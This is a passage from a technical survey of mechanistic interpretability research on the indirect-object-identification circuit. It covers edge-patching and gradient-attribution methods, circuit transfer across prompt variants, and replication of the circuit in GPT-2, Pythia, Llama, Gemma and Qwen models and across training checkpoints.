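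The toy model with a limit shows how this differs from path patching. In that model, $p = 2h$, $r = \min(h + p,\, 2)$ and $y = r + 0.5h$, and $h$ is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC would proceed as follows:

| Edge | Output before | Output after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r \to y$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | Keep |
| $h \to y$ | 2.5 | 2.0 | Keep |
| $h \to r$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | Remove |
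| $p \to r$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | Keep |
| $h \to p$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | Keep |

Replacing the edge from $p$ to $r$ lowers the output by 2 here because ACDC has already removed the edge from $h$ to $r$. In the intact model, it would lower the output by only 1. Path patching measures every link in the same intact model, whereas each ACDC decision depends on the earlier ones. ACDC still needs a new run for each edge it tries, so it saves more researcher time than computing time.

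### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the result of each replacement instead of carrying it out. As in edge patching, the receiver's input changes by the difference between the sender's two outputs. If that difference is small, its effect on the final measure $L$ is roughly the difference multiplied by the slope of $L$:

$$L_{\text{patched}} - L \;\approx\; (z_S' - z_S) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_R}$$

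Here $z_S$ and $z_S'$ are the sender's outputs on the original and new prompts, and $x_R$ is the receiver's input on the original prompt. Running the model once on each prompt gives all the differences, and one backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a network, gives all the slopes. For 200 pairs of prompts, this takes 400 forward passes and 200 backward passes, however many edges the model has.

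The estimate is exact if the measure depends linearly on the receiver's input. It fails when the slope on the original prompt poorly predicts the effect of a large change. In the toy model, $r$ is already at its limit, so a small change in its input has no effect and the slope is zero. EAP therefore gives the edge from $p$ to $r$ a score of zero, although replacing it lowers the output by 1. Similarly, if an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query makes little difference, but a large change could redirect its attention.

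The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are their token embeddings, the score is

$$(z_S' - z_S) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_R}\right|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{n}(e - e')}$$

As $h$ rises from 0 to 1 in the toy model, $r$ stays below its limit for the first two thirds of the way. The average slope is therefore 2/3, and the two edges into $r$ get these scores:

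| Edge | Actual replacement | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h \to r$ | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| $p \to r$ | −1 | 0 | −1.33 |

The EAP-IG scores add up to −2, the effect of replacing both edges together. The method divides this effect between the two edges, so neither score predicts the effect of replacing only one. The average also needs enough points, since five would give a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.67. Arora and colleagues, who used ten backward passes, cite evidence that integrated gradients are noisy in deep models and take a lot of computation to calculate accurately.

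They applied the idea to nodes rather than edges, and their formula varies only the node in question:

$$\Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\, d\alpha$$

where $m$ is the measure, $\Delta v$ is the difference between the node's two values, and $\alpha$ moves the node from one value to the other. For a node with a single value, such as a neuron, the exact integral equals the effect of ordinary activation patching. It therefore also misses backups, such as $b$ in the earlier model $y = q + (1 - q)b$. Moving the whole input, as EAP-IG does, would also reduce $q$ along the way and give $b$ a score of 1/2.

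### Software and current use

The greater-than experiments used the rust-circuit library. Miller and colleagues later released AutoCircuit, which includes many kinds of ablation and several automated searches. TransformerLens, a library that gives researchers access to a model's internal activations, supports experiments on much larger models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters grade text.

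They first ranked edges with a form of EAP that also scores connections between token positions. The original prompt deserved the higher rating in half of their prompt pairs, and the corrupted prompt did in the other half. Adding the scores directly would have made real effects cancel, so they corrected for the direction. They then checked the ranking with interventions, starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring the highest-ranked edges. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in the model's rating. For Gemma-3-12B, it recovered almost nothing on two tasks, which the ranking alone would not have revealed.

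Researchers also use interventions to check attribution graphs, which show how much each internal unit contributes to later units and to the output on a given prompt. Arora and colleagues make these contributions easier to calculate by treating attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's response as constants during the backward pass. They then test the resulting circuits by replacing activations in the original model.

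Treating attention weights as constants hides any effect that works by changing where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. A graph built this way could show the name movers copying "Mary", but it would omit the S-inhibition heads' role in directing them to her name. Path patching into the queries can measure that effect.

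## Testing the circuit on other prompts

Wang and colleagues used sentences from the same 15 templates to find and test their circuit, so their results describe how GPT-2 small completes those sentences. The circuit includes heads at positions such as S2 and S1+1, which a differently built sentence may not have. The knockouts also depend on the templates, because they insert averages computed for each position of each template. No template repeats both names, so a head that matters only when both are repeated would have shown no effect in any experiment.

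Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares this kind of research to drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Trott mainly discusses whether a finding in one model holds in others, but notes that the choice of prompts raises the same problem.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that some of the circuit's worst failures on its own task were on sentences with romantic contexts. They expect larger discrepancies on untested data, even if the prompts change only slightly.

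### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to design prompts that should mislead GPT-2 small. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. In one prompt, they added "Mary had a good day" just before the sentence in which John gives her some milk. They used five such sentences, all unrelated to the rest of the prompt. As a control, they put the subject's name in the added sentence instead, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

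| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject repeated again | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object repeated | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does not cause the errors. The model did slightly better when the sentence was about "John" and much worse when it was about "Mary".

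The result supports the idea that GPT-2 small relies on detecting repetition, but it doesn't fit the written solution exactly. That solution removes every repeated name, which would leave no answer here, and the model should then favour each name about equally. But it favoured the correct name on more than three quarters of the prompts, so something other than how often each name occurs must affect its output.

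Wang and colleagues caution that, with enough effort, someone could have found such simple adversarial examples without knowing the circuit. They also do not fully understand why the examples work. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, a pattern that neither the original prompts nor the ABC prompts could have revealed. The experiment tested the whole model, so it did not show whether the 26 heads on their own would make the same mistakes.

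### Running the circuit on the misleading prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts that repeat the indirect object. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention it twice, by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink. Their "TripleIO" prompts add another sentence, such as "Mary sat on a bench". They expected the known algorithm to have no clear output on DoubleIO prompts, and to suppress "Mary" as the most repeated name and output "John" on TripleIO prompts.

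They measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind. The extended circuit in the table is one that they built afterwards.

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The model's performance fell with each extra "Mary", as Wang and colleagues would have predicted, but the circuit's performance barely fell. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's. The circuit supposedly works by removing repeated names, yet it solved these prompts even though that method fails on them.

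Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout procedure. In the intact model, the duplicate token and induction heads respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", so the S-inhibition heads receive conflicting signals, one against each name. The published circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, because the original templates have no second "Mary". The faithfulness test therefore replaces their outputs at the second "Mary" with averages, which removes the signal against "Mary" and leaves the one against "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" and stress that it is a by-product of the test, not how the model solves the task.

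The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends to the second "John" more than twice as much. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9 show a similar shift. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

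### Which heads the model reuses

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching to find out how the full model handles the new prompts. The same name movers had the largest direct effects on the logits, and the same S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. The heads that fed the S-inhibition heads' values at S2 were also similar. Those heads had the opposite effect at the second "Mary". Patching them there raised the logit difference, so they normally push the model towards the wrong name.

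The extended circuits therefore contain the same 26 heads as the original. The researchers count 110 edges in the original circuit. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit adds another 10 from the third. The added edges lower the circuit's scores to slightly below the model's, which is closer to the model's real behaviour.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses much of the same machinery on both kinds of prompt. But the complete overlap in heads is partly a result of the method, since Nainani and colleagues started from the published circuit and added to it. The extended circuits also fall further short of the model than the original circuit does on its own prompts, so they may be missing something specific to the new prompts.

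It is still unclear what determines which of two repeated names the model predicts. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes first in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues point to head 2.2, a previous token head that mostly attends to whichever name comes first. In the published account, however, previous token heads help the model detect repeated names. Attending to "Mary" should then make the model more likely to suppress her name, but the opposite happens. Nainani and colleagues leave a fuller study of the mechanism to future work.

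### Finding a circuit on one variant and scoring it on another

Nainani and colleagues extended one circuit to cover new prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, instead found a separate circuit for each variant of a task and tested whether it worked on the others. Their IOI variants included both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and these:

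| Variant | How it differs from the Mary and John sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The main clause becomes "John was given drink by" | Mary |
| Filler | The words "Mary was talking on the phone" come before John gives the drink | Mary |
| Three people | Sam goes to the store too, and the main clause becomes "John and Mary gave a drink to" | Sam |
| Letters | The two people are "Person X" and "Person Y", X gives the drink, and the prompt ends in "Person" | Y |

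For each variant, they used EAP-IG to rank the edges on 600 prompts and kept the top 5%, which in GPT-2 small is about 1,600 edges. They then scored the circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on 200 from each of the others. The scores are normalised, so 1 matches the full model and 0 the fully ablated one. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small:

| Found on | ABBA | BABA | Passive | Filler | Three people |
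|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| BABA | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | **0.52** | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Filler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 | **0.56** | 0.37 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | **0.56** |

The bold scores are for circuits tested on their own variant. Each is the right standard for the other scores in its column, which use the same test prompts. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed if a circuit scores lower than the column's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts would explain. By this rule, one of the seven pairs of IOI variants in GPT-2 small failed in both directions, and the other six failed in only one. Across four tasks and three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They take the two-way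 failures as their strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within a single task.

But four of the five bold scores are below 0.6, so those circuits leave out more than 40% of the effect they are supposed to explain, even on the prompts that produced them. When such a circuit scores poorly on another variant, the cause may be that the search missed important edges. This is likely because the BABA circuit beats the passive, filler and three-person circuits on their own prompts, by as much as 0.33. For each of these variants, the search on its own prompts missed a better circuit of the same size.

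GPT-2 small is also less accurate on some variants. It answers 99% of ABBA prompts correctly, but only 68% of filler prompts and 61% of prompts with three people. Rai and colleagues warn that a drop in score on a harder variant may reflect its difficulty rather than a different mechanism. They also warn against drawing conclusions from weak circuits. With EAP, the cruder gradient method, six of the seven IOI circuits in GPT-2 small scored below 0.3 on their own variants. The three-person circuit scored −0.85, worse than the fully ablated model.

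### Three explanations of a failed transfer

A circuit can fail on new prompts because the model uses another mechanism there, because the circuit was already incomplete, or because the ablation no longer suits the prompts. The score alone does not distinguish between them, but each predicts a different result when a researcher changes one part of the test:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
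|---|---|---|
| The ablation does not suit the new prompts | Keep the circuit's edges between heads, but rebuild the replacement values and let its heads work at the corresponding new positions | The score moves close to the model's |
| The circuit was incomplete | Find a circuit on the new prompts, add its extra edges to the old circuit, and score the result on the original prompts | The extra edges help on the original prompts too |
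| The model uses another mechanism | In the intact model, knock out the parts found only in the new circuit, then those found only in the old one | Each knockout mainly harms the prompts on which that circuit was found |

Starting with the ablation makes sense because an unsuitable one would distort the other comparisons. The knockouts in the last row should remove groups of components together, since backup components could hide the effect of removing one at a time. The model might also use the old mechanism plus something extra on the new prompts. Knocking out the old parts would then harm performance on both sets of prompts, while knocking out the extra parts would harm it only on the new prompts.

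The DoubleIO result mostly fits the first explanation. The circuit's excess score disappeared when Nainani and colleagues kept the relevant paths from the second "Mary", and path patching found no new class of heads. It is partly a matter of definition whether this is a fault in the test or a gap in the circuit, because the original circuit could not have specified what happens at a token that its templates did not contain.

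The replacement values may also explain why Rai and colleagues did not see the same inflated scores on their filler prompts, which repeat "Mary" in the same way. Their corrupted prompts change only the second "John". The second "Mary" comes before it, so the model computes the same values there in both runs, and the ablation preserves the signal against "Mary".

Repeating the search with a more accurate method helps distinguish an incomplete circuit from a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, ablating each edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. They used 200 prompts per circuit, so the scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, but the gap between scores within each method is informative. "Names" below means ordinary two-person prompts in both orders, and "own" is the score of the circuit found on the target variant.

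| Found on → scored on | EAP-IG: transferred / own | Direct ablation: transferred / own |
|---|---|---|
| Filler → names | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| ABBA → BABA | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.94 |
| Names → three people | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 1.06 |
| Names → letters | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.90 |
| Letters → names | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.94 |

The failure from filler to names disappears with direct ablation, so it probably came from a poor search. The other failures remain, even though the circuits now score well on their own variants. Transfer fails from ABBA to BABA and from two people to three, but works in the reverse directions. In each pair, one circuit may therefore contain what both variants need, while the other contains only part of it. The published circuit also scores differently on the two name orders.

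The letter prompts are the most likely to use a different mechanism, because transfer to and from them fails with both methods. One possible reason is that they end in "Person", which has already occurred three times, each time followed by one of the letters. An ordinary induction head at the last position could attend directly to those letters, which it cannot do when the prompt ends in "to". Path patching from the induction heads at END would test this guess.

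The EAP-IG results also give some evidence against separate mechanisms. The BABA circuit, found without any letter prompts, scored 0.85 on names and 0.77 on letters, so a single set of edges can do fairly well on both. But a good score on two kinds of prompt does not prove that they share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues also searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of IOI prompts and prompts with repeated sequences to continue. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on each task, although the circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on sequences and the one found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI. Most of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or the other of those two circuits, so the search had apparently combined two mechanisms.

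Comparing lists of edges also does not settle whether a model uses the same mechanism on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for names and letters had an overlap of 0.30, where 1 means identical, but even circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this with a copying task in five Pythia models. They ran ACDC separately on prompts made of common and rare tokens and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed with token frequency, but edges found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between the groups also gave no reliable evidence of different computations.

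Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests detected differences in the circuits' structure and function. A similar control would make a claim about names and letters more convincing. Makou and colleagues also advise repeating the search several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, so that chance differences between searches are not mistaken for differences between prompts.

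## Repeating the study in other models and during training

The 26 heads belong to one trained network, and their numbers don't identify matching heads in other networks. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 small again from different random starting weights, head 9.9 would probably do something else, because the heads within a layer differ only in those weights before training. Anyone who repeats the study therefore has to decide what should stay the same.

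### What can be reproduced

At least four things could match between two models:

| What is reproduced | What has to match | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both models prefer "Mary" to "John" | Logit differences |
| Kinds of heads | Both have heads that copy names, heads that detect repetition, and so on | Tests of each head's attention and output, and an effect on the task |
| Connections | The same kinds of heads feed one another through the same inputs | Path patching between groups of heads |
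| Algorithm | Both find the repeated name, exclude it and copy the other | Interventions on one step that change the later steps as predicted |

A match in one row doesn't guarantee a match in the next. A model could prefer "Mary" because it favours whichever name has occurred least often, without any heads like the S-inhibition heads. It could also have induction heads and name movers that never pass information to each other on this task. A model built on Mamba, which has no attention heads, could even use the same algorithm, finding the repeated name and excluding it by other means.

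Trott proposes five ways in which two circuits can correspond. Two of them, function and relations to other components, roughly match the second and third rows of the table. The other three are position in the network, when a component appears in training, and location in the space of the model's weights. Trott considers only a match in function strictly necessary to say that two circuits do the same thing, but argues that the other matches strengthen the claim. As an example of matching relations, Trott cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found analogous circuit structures in models trained on different languages.

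### GPT-2 medium

In the closest replication, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick repeated the backward search in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads (384 in all). The model gave the correct name a higher score than the incorrect one on all 1,000 of their prompts.

Their comparison prompts changed only S2, from the subject's name to the indirect object's, so that the other name became the right answer. They patched paths from each head to the logits, then to the name movers' queries, then to the values of the inhibition heads. They found these groups:

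| Function | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the remaining name | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 |
| Turn the name movers away from the subject | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 |
| Lower the score of a name | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 |
| Detect the repetition by induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others |

The paper mostly lists the third inhibition head as 13.13, but lists it as 13.14 when describing the search. Duplicate token heads also fed into the inhibition heads. A test on repeated random tokens supported the labels of both kinds of head that detect repetition.

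The behaviour, the main kinds of heads and the connections between them therefore reappear. The groups also come in the same order, although the inhibition heads and name movers start slightly earlier relative to the model's depth.

Head 19.1 is the clearest difference from GPT-2 small. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score, which helps performance, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small hurt performance by attending to "Mary" and lowering that name's score. Head 19.1 had the largest direct effect of any head. Its query depends mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, a mostly different set from the heads that affect the name movers' queries. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be able to control name movers separately from heads that lower a name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small both kinds attend to the indirect object.

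Like 10.7, this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, but its inputs and its role in the algorithm are different. GPT-2 medium has two ways to avoid predicting "John". One steers the name movers away from that name, and the other lowers its score directly.

### Testing the connections on another task

Besides comparing lists of heads, Merullo and colleagues studied a second task, in which the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and must name the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

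Each stage of path patching kept the top 2% of heads. Of the 32 heads that appeared in either task's circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. The colour task used three "content gatherer" heads, which direct the name movers' attention, in place of the three inhibition heads and head 19.1. GPT-2 medium's circuit for comparing years overlapped much less with the IOI circuit, sharing only three of its 18 components.

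The inhibition heads were active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. If the account from IOI was right, pointing them at the two wrong colours should make the name movers avoid those colours. The researchers forced this attention pattern on different sets of heads:

| Heads made to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
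| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The name movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The intervention required knowing the wrong answers in advance, so it did not give the model a new ability, but it did test the connection between the inhibition heads and the name movers. The inhibition heads changed the name movers as expected from the IOI circuit, even though the prompts had no people and no indirect object.

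Inhibition head 12.3 also directly lowers the logit of the word it attends to. The researchers judged this effect too small to explain the improvement, and the shift in the name movers' attention supports their judgment. This result is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than similar labels would be.

### Llama, Gemma and Qwen models

Studies of newer model families have usually tested the behaviour or the size of the circuit rather than repeating the whole backward search. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) analyses IOI in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It extracts a "core", a limited set of directions in the model's internal state, and tests whether flipping the core reverses the answer. The researchers extracted the cores from 165 sentence frames and tested them on 27 others with 40 new names, as well as on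 the original 15 templates.

In one experiment they extracted a core at END alone. Flipping it reversed the answer in all six models. Flipping the simplest alternative, the single direction along which the activations varied most, had no effect in any of them. Flipping a direction based on the difference between average activations partly reversed the answer in GPT-2 small but hardly affected the other models. A researcher who tested this difference-based method only in GPT-2 small could therefore have overestimated how well it generalizes.

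The models also differed in how concentrated the information was. At S2 alone, 13 directions were enough to meet the paper's cutoff in GPT-2 small, compared with 64 in GPT-2 medium, 200 in Qwen2.5 and 448 in Gemma-2. In GPT-2 large and LLaMA-3.1, neither S2 nor END alone was enough. The larger numbers may be partly due to wider residual streams.

These results show that the information that decides between the names occupies a limited part of the internal state in all six models, but not which heads put it there. By the later layers, the state at END may already contain the answer, in which case flipping it would reverse the output regardless of the algorithm that produced it.

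Rai and colleagues also tested circuits on variants of the IOI prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen, a circuit found on ABBA prompts scored 0.86 on BABA prompts, 0.04 below the circuit found on BABA prompts. In GPT-2 small, the gap was 0.33. The two name orders therefore seem to share much more of the recovered circuit in Qwen than in GPT-2 small.

That could be a real difference between the models, since a more capable model might treat the two orders more uniformly. But the same percentage of edges is also a far larger number in a 7-billion-parameter model than in GPT-2 small, and a larger circuit can include more of the edges each order depends on. Repeating the comparison at several circuit sizes would help separate these explanations.

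Senthil Kumar applied circuit condensation, which alternates pruning with training, to eight models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For IOI, the condensed circuits were on average 17.7 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models. Removing a condensed circuit lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50, while removing the same number of random edges lowered it only to 0.98. Compact IOI circuits can therefore be trained into all four families, but functional tests are still needed to show whether their heads are name movers or S-inhibition heads.

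Newer architectures also complicate the procedure. Every head in GPT-2 has its own query, key and value, but in some newer models several heads share one set of keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which studies IOI in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models, lists 28 query heads but only 4 key-value heads for each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, so seven query heads share each set. When an earlier head changes a key, the change reaches all seven. Patching the key for only one of them therefore tests an effect that could not occur alone in the normal model.

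The prompts can also differ between models. *Architecture, Not Scale* samples 500 sentences per model and keeps those in which both names are single tokens. A name may be one token for Pythia and two for Qwen, so the same filter can produce different test sets. Ideally, a comparison of the two models would use only sentences that pass the filter for both.

### Following the circuit through training

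Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied the same question across model sizes and over the course of training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They used the Pythia models, which share training data and each have 154 public checkpoints, from before training to about 300 billion tokens. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured behaviour in models with up to 12 billion.

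At each checkpoint they scored every edge with EAP-IG, a gradient method, because testing each edge separately at so many checkpoints would have taken too long. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They tested four tasks. For IOI they used 70 prompts from the original generator and corrupted them by replacing S2 with the indirect object's name, as in the GPT-2 medium study. They then used path patching to check the types of heads and the connections between them.

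All the models except the smallest, Pythia-70M, reached about the same final performance on IOI. Those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest. The 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it more slowly, at about the same pace as Pythia-160M.

The heads appeared on a similar schedule. Tigges and colleagues scored each head in a circuit for each type of behaviour, such as copying a name, and added up the scores at every checkpoint. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that earlier layers predict, appeared around the same time but developed at different speeds.

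This timing suggests that the name movers make the behaviour possible, but it doesn't prove it, because many other things change early in training. The checkpoints are also too far apart to establish the exact order in which the heads and the behaviour appear. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and from step 1,000 onwards the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the window from 2 to 8 billion tokens contains only about three of them.

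After that, the behaviour stayed fairly stable while some heads changed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 started to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which matters for comparing years, stopped predicting the next item in a series near the end of training, just as head 11.0 started to do so. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady during such changes, but they did not test this.

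### Measuring whether the algorithm persists

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first reverse-engineered the IOI circuit in the final version of Pythia-160M. They then measured how much of each step the expected kinds of heads accounted for at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. For a receiver $R$ and a group of heads $G$, their appendix describes a ratio of this form:

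$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\sum_{h \in G} |\text{effect of } h \text{ through } R|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |\text{effect of } h \text{ through } R|}$$

Here each effect is the change in the logit difference after path patching. They calculated three shares:

| Step | Receiver $R$ | Group $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | Logits | Name movers and copy suppression heads |
| Directing the name movers | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
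| Detecting the repetition | S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate token heads |

Suppose four heads affect the logits by −0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and the first two are name movers. Name movers then account for 75% of the total effect (0.9/1.2). Later in training, those two heads stop copying names and their effects fall to −0.2 and −0.1, while the other two become name movers with effects of −0.6 and −0.3. The share is still 75%. The measure is designed so that it can stay constant even when every name mover is replaced.

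A head counted as a name mover if its copy score was above 10%, and as a copy suppression head if its copy suppression score was above 10%. It also had to help with the task, as shown by a lower logit difference when it was patched. Under a stricter test for S-inhibition heads, removing a head's position signal had to lower the logit difference, reduce the name movers' attention to the indirect object and increase their attention to the subject. For the last group, the researchers looked for above-average induction or duplicate token scores and inspected the attention patterns by hand.

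They calculated the shares for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For Pythia-160M, they used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and for the larger models, about a third of those checkpoints. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. None changed dramatically when individual heads gained or lost a function.

This is good evidence that the same three steps continue through training. The direct test of the S-inhibition heads is especially useful because it measures their effect on the name movers as well as where they attend. But a share of 50% means that other heads account for as much of the effect as the expected ones, so two models could both score 50% and differ entirely in what produces the other half.

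The 10% threshold for name movers is also low. The name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%, so a Pythia head could qualify while copying names far less reliably, as long as it helped with the task. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that checkpoints can still be compared if the thresholds stay the same. That is a reasonable argument for tracking changes over time, but it gives less support to the claim that Pythia and GPT-2 have the same kind of head.

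The circuits also differed between models. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Pythia-160M still performed the algorithm's step of detecting the repetition, using induction heads.

### Copy suppression helps in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help in Pythia by lowering the score of "John" instead of "Mary". According to them, both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. In their circuit diagram for Pythia-160M, the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers but not the copy suppression heads.

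This resembles head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, which also lowers the subject's score and receives signals from different heads. In this respect, GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small.

A difference in method is unlikely to explain the change from harmful to helpful. The Pythia and GPT-2 medium studies swapped the names' roles instead of using three unrelated names. But when Zhang and Nanda used role-swapped prompts in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 still lowered the logit difference.

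The selection rule for Pythia is a more serious concern because it kept only heads that help, so it would have excluded a harmful copy suppression head. However, the denominator of the share for the final step includes the effects of all heads, even harmful ones. The selected heads accounted for more than 70% of that total, so harmful and unclassified heads together made up less than 30%. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the two negative heads are among the five with the largest direct effects.

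If Pythia's copy suppression heads respond to the most repeated name, adding more mentions of "Mary" to the prompt should make them suppress that name. Path patching from these heads on such prompts would test whether they respond to the number of repetitions or to some narrower pattern.

### Circuit size and stability

Tigges and colleagues report that larger Pythia models tended to have larger IOI circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of nodes in the circuit. The correlation comes from only a few model sizes. They conclude that as models grow, more heads take on the same roles instead of each head becoming more specialised. GPT-2 medium's longer list of name movers fits this pattern.

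Changes in a circuit's membership were measured by dividing the number of nodes that two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. Two circuits with 20 nodes in common and 30 different nodes between them would score 0.67. Larger models generally had higher scores and fewer abrupt changes. Circuits also became more similar to the final circuit as training went on, although nodes continued to enter and leave.

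Some of this turnover may come from the search. With 70 prompts and an 80% threshold, a small change in an edge's estimated score can move a borderline head in or out, even if the model has barely changed. Repeating the search at one checkpoint with different prompts would show how much turnover the search alone produces.

### Different random seeds

These comparisons all involve models that differ in size, data or amount of training. A simpler test is to retrain the same model, changing only the random seed. Trott ran this test on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and measured attention on ordinary English stories at 16 checkpoints.

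Heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared at nearly the same point in training across seeds, around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between two training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier and more sharply, and reached a higher peak.

The locations of the heads varied much more across seeds. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest head tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. So even with the same architecture and data, matching a list of head numbers is a poor test of replication.

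Heads of this kind mark the token after "John" in the IOI circuit, so the result makes it more likely that models trained from other seeds would also have them. It does not show that those models would use them for IOI, because Trott measured only attention and notes that this cannot establish what a head contributes to the model's predictions. A direct test would be to train GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M with several seeds, repeat path patching in each, and compare the kinds of heads and their connections.

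Many circuit studies also report several seeds, but for a different purpose. Senthil Kumar ran the condensation procedure with three seeds, starting each run from the same pretrained model. Agreement between the runs shows that the procedure is stable, but not that pretraining the model again would produce the same circuit.

### Fine-tuning and deliberate corruption

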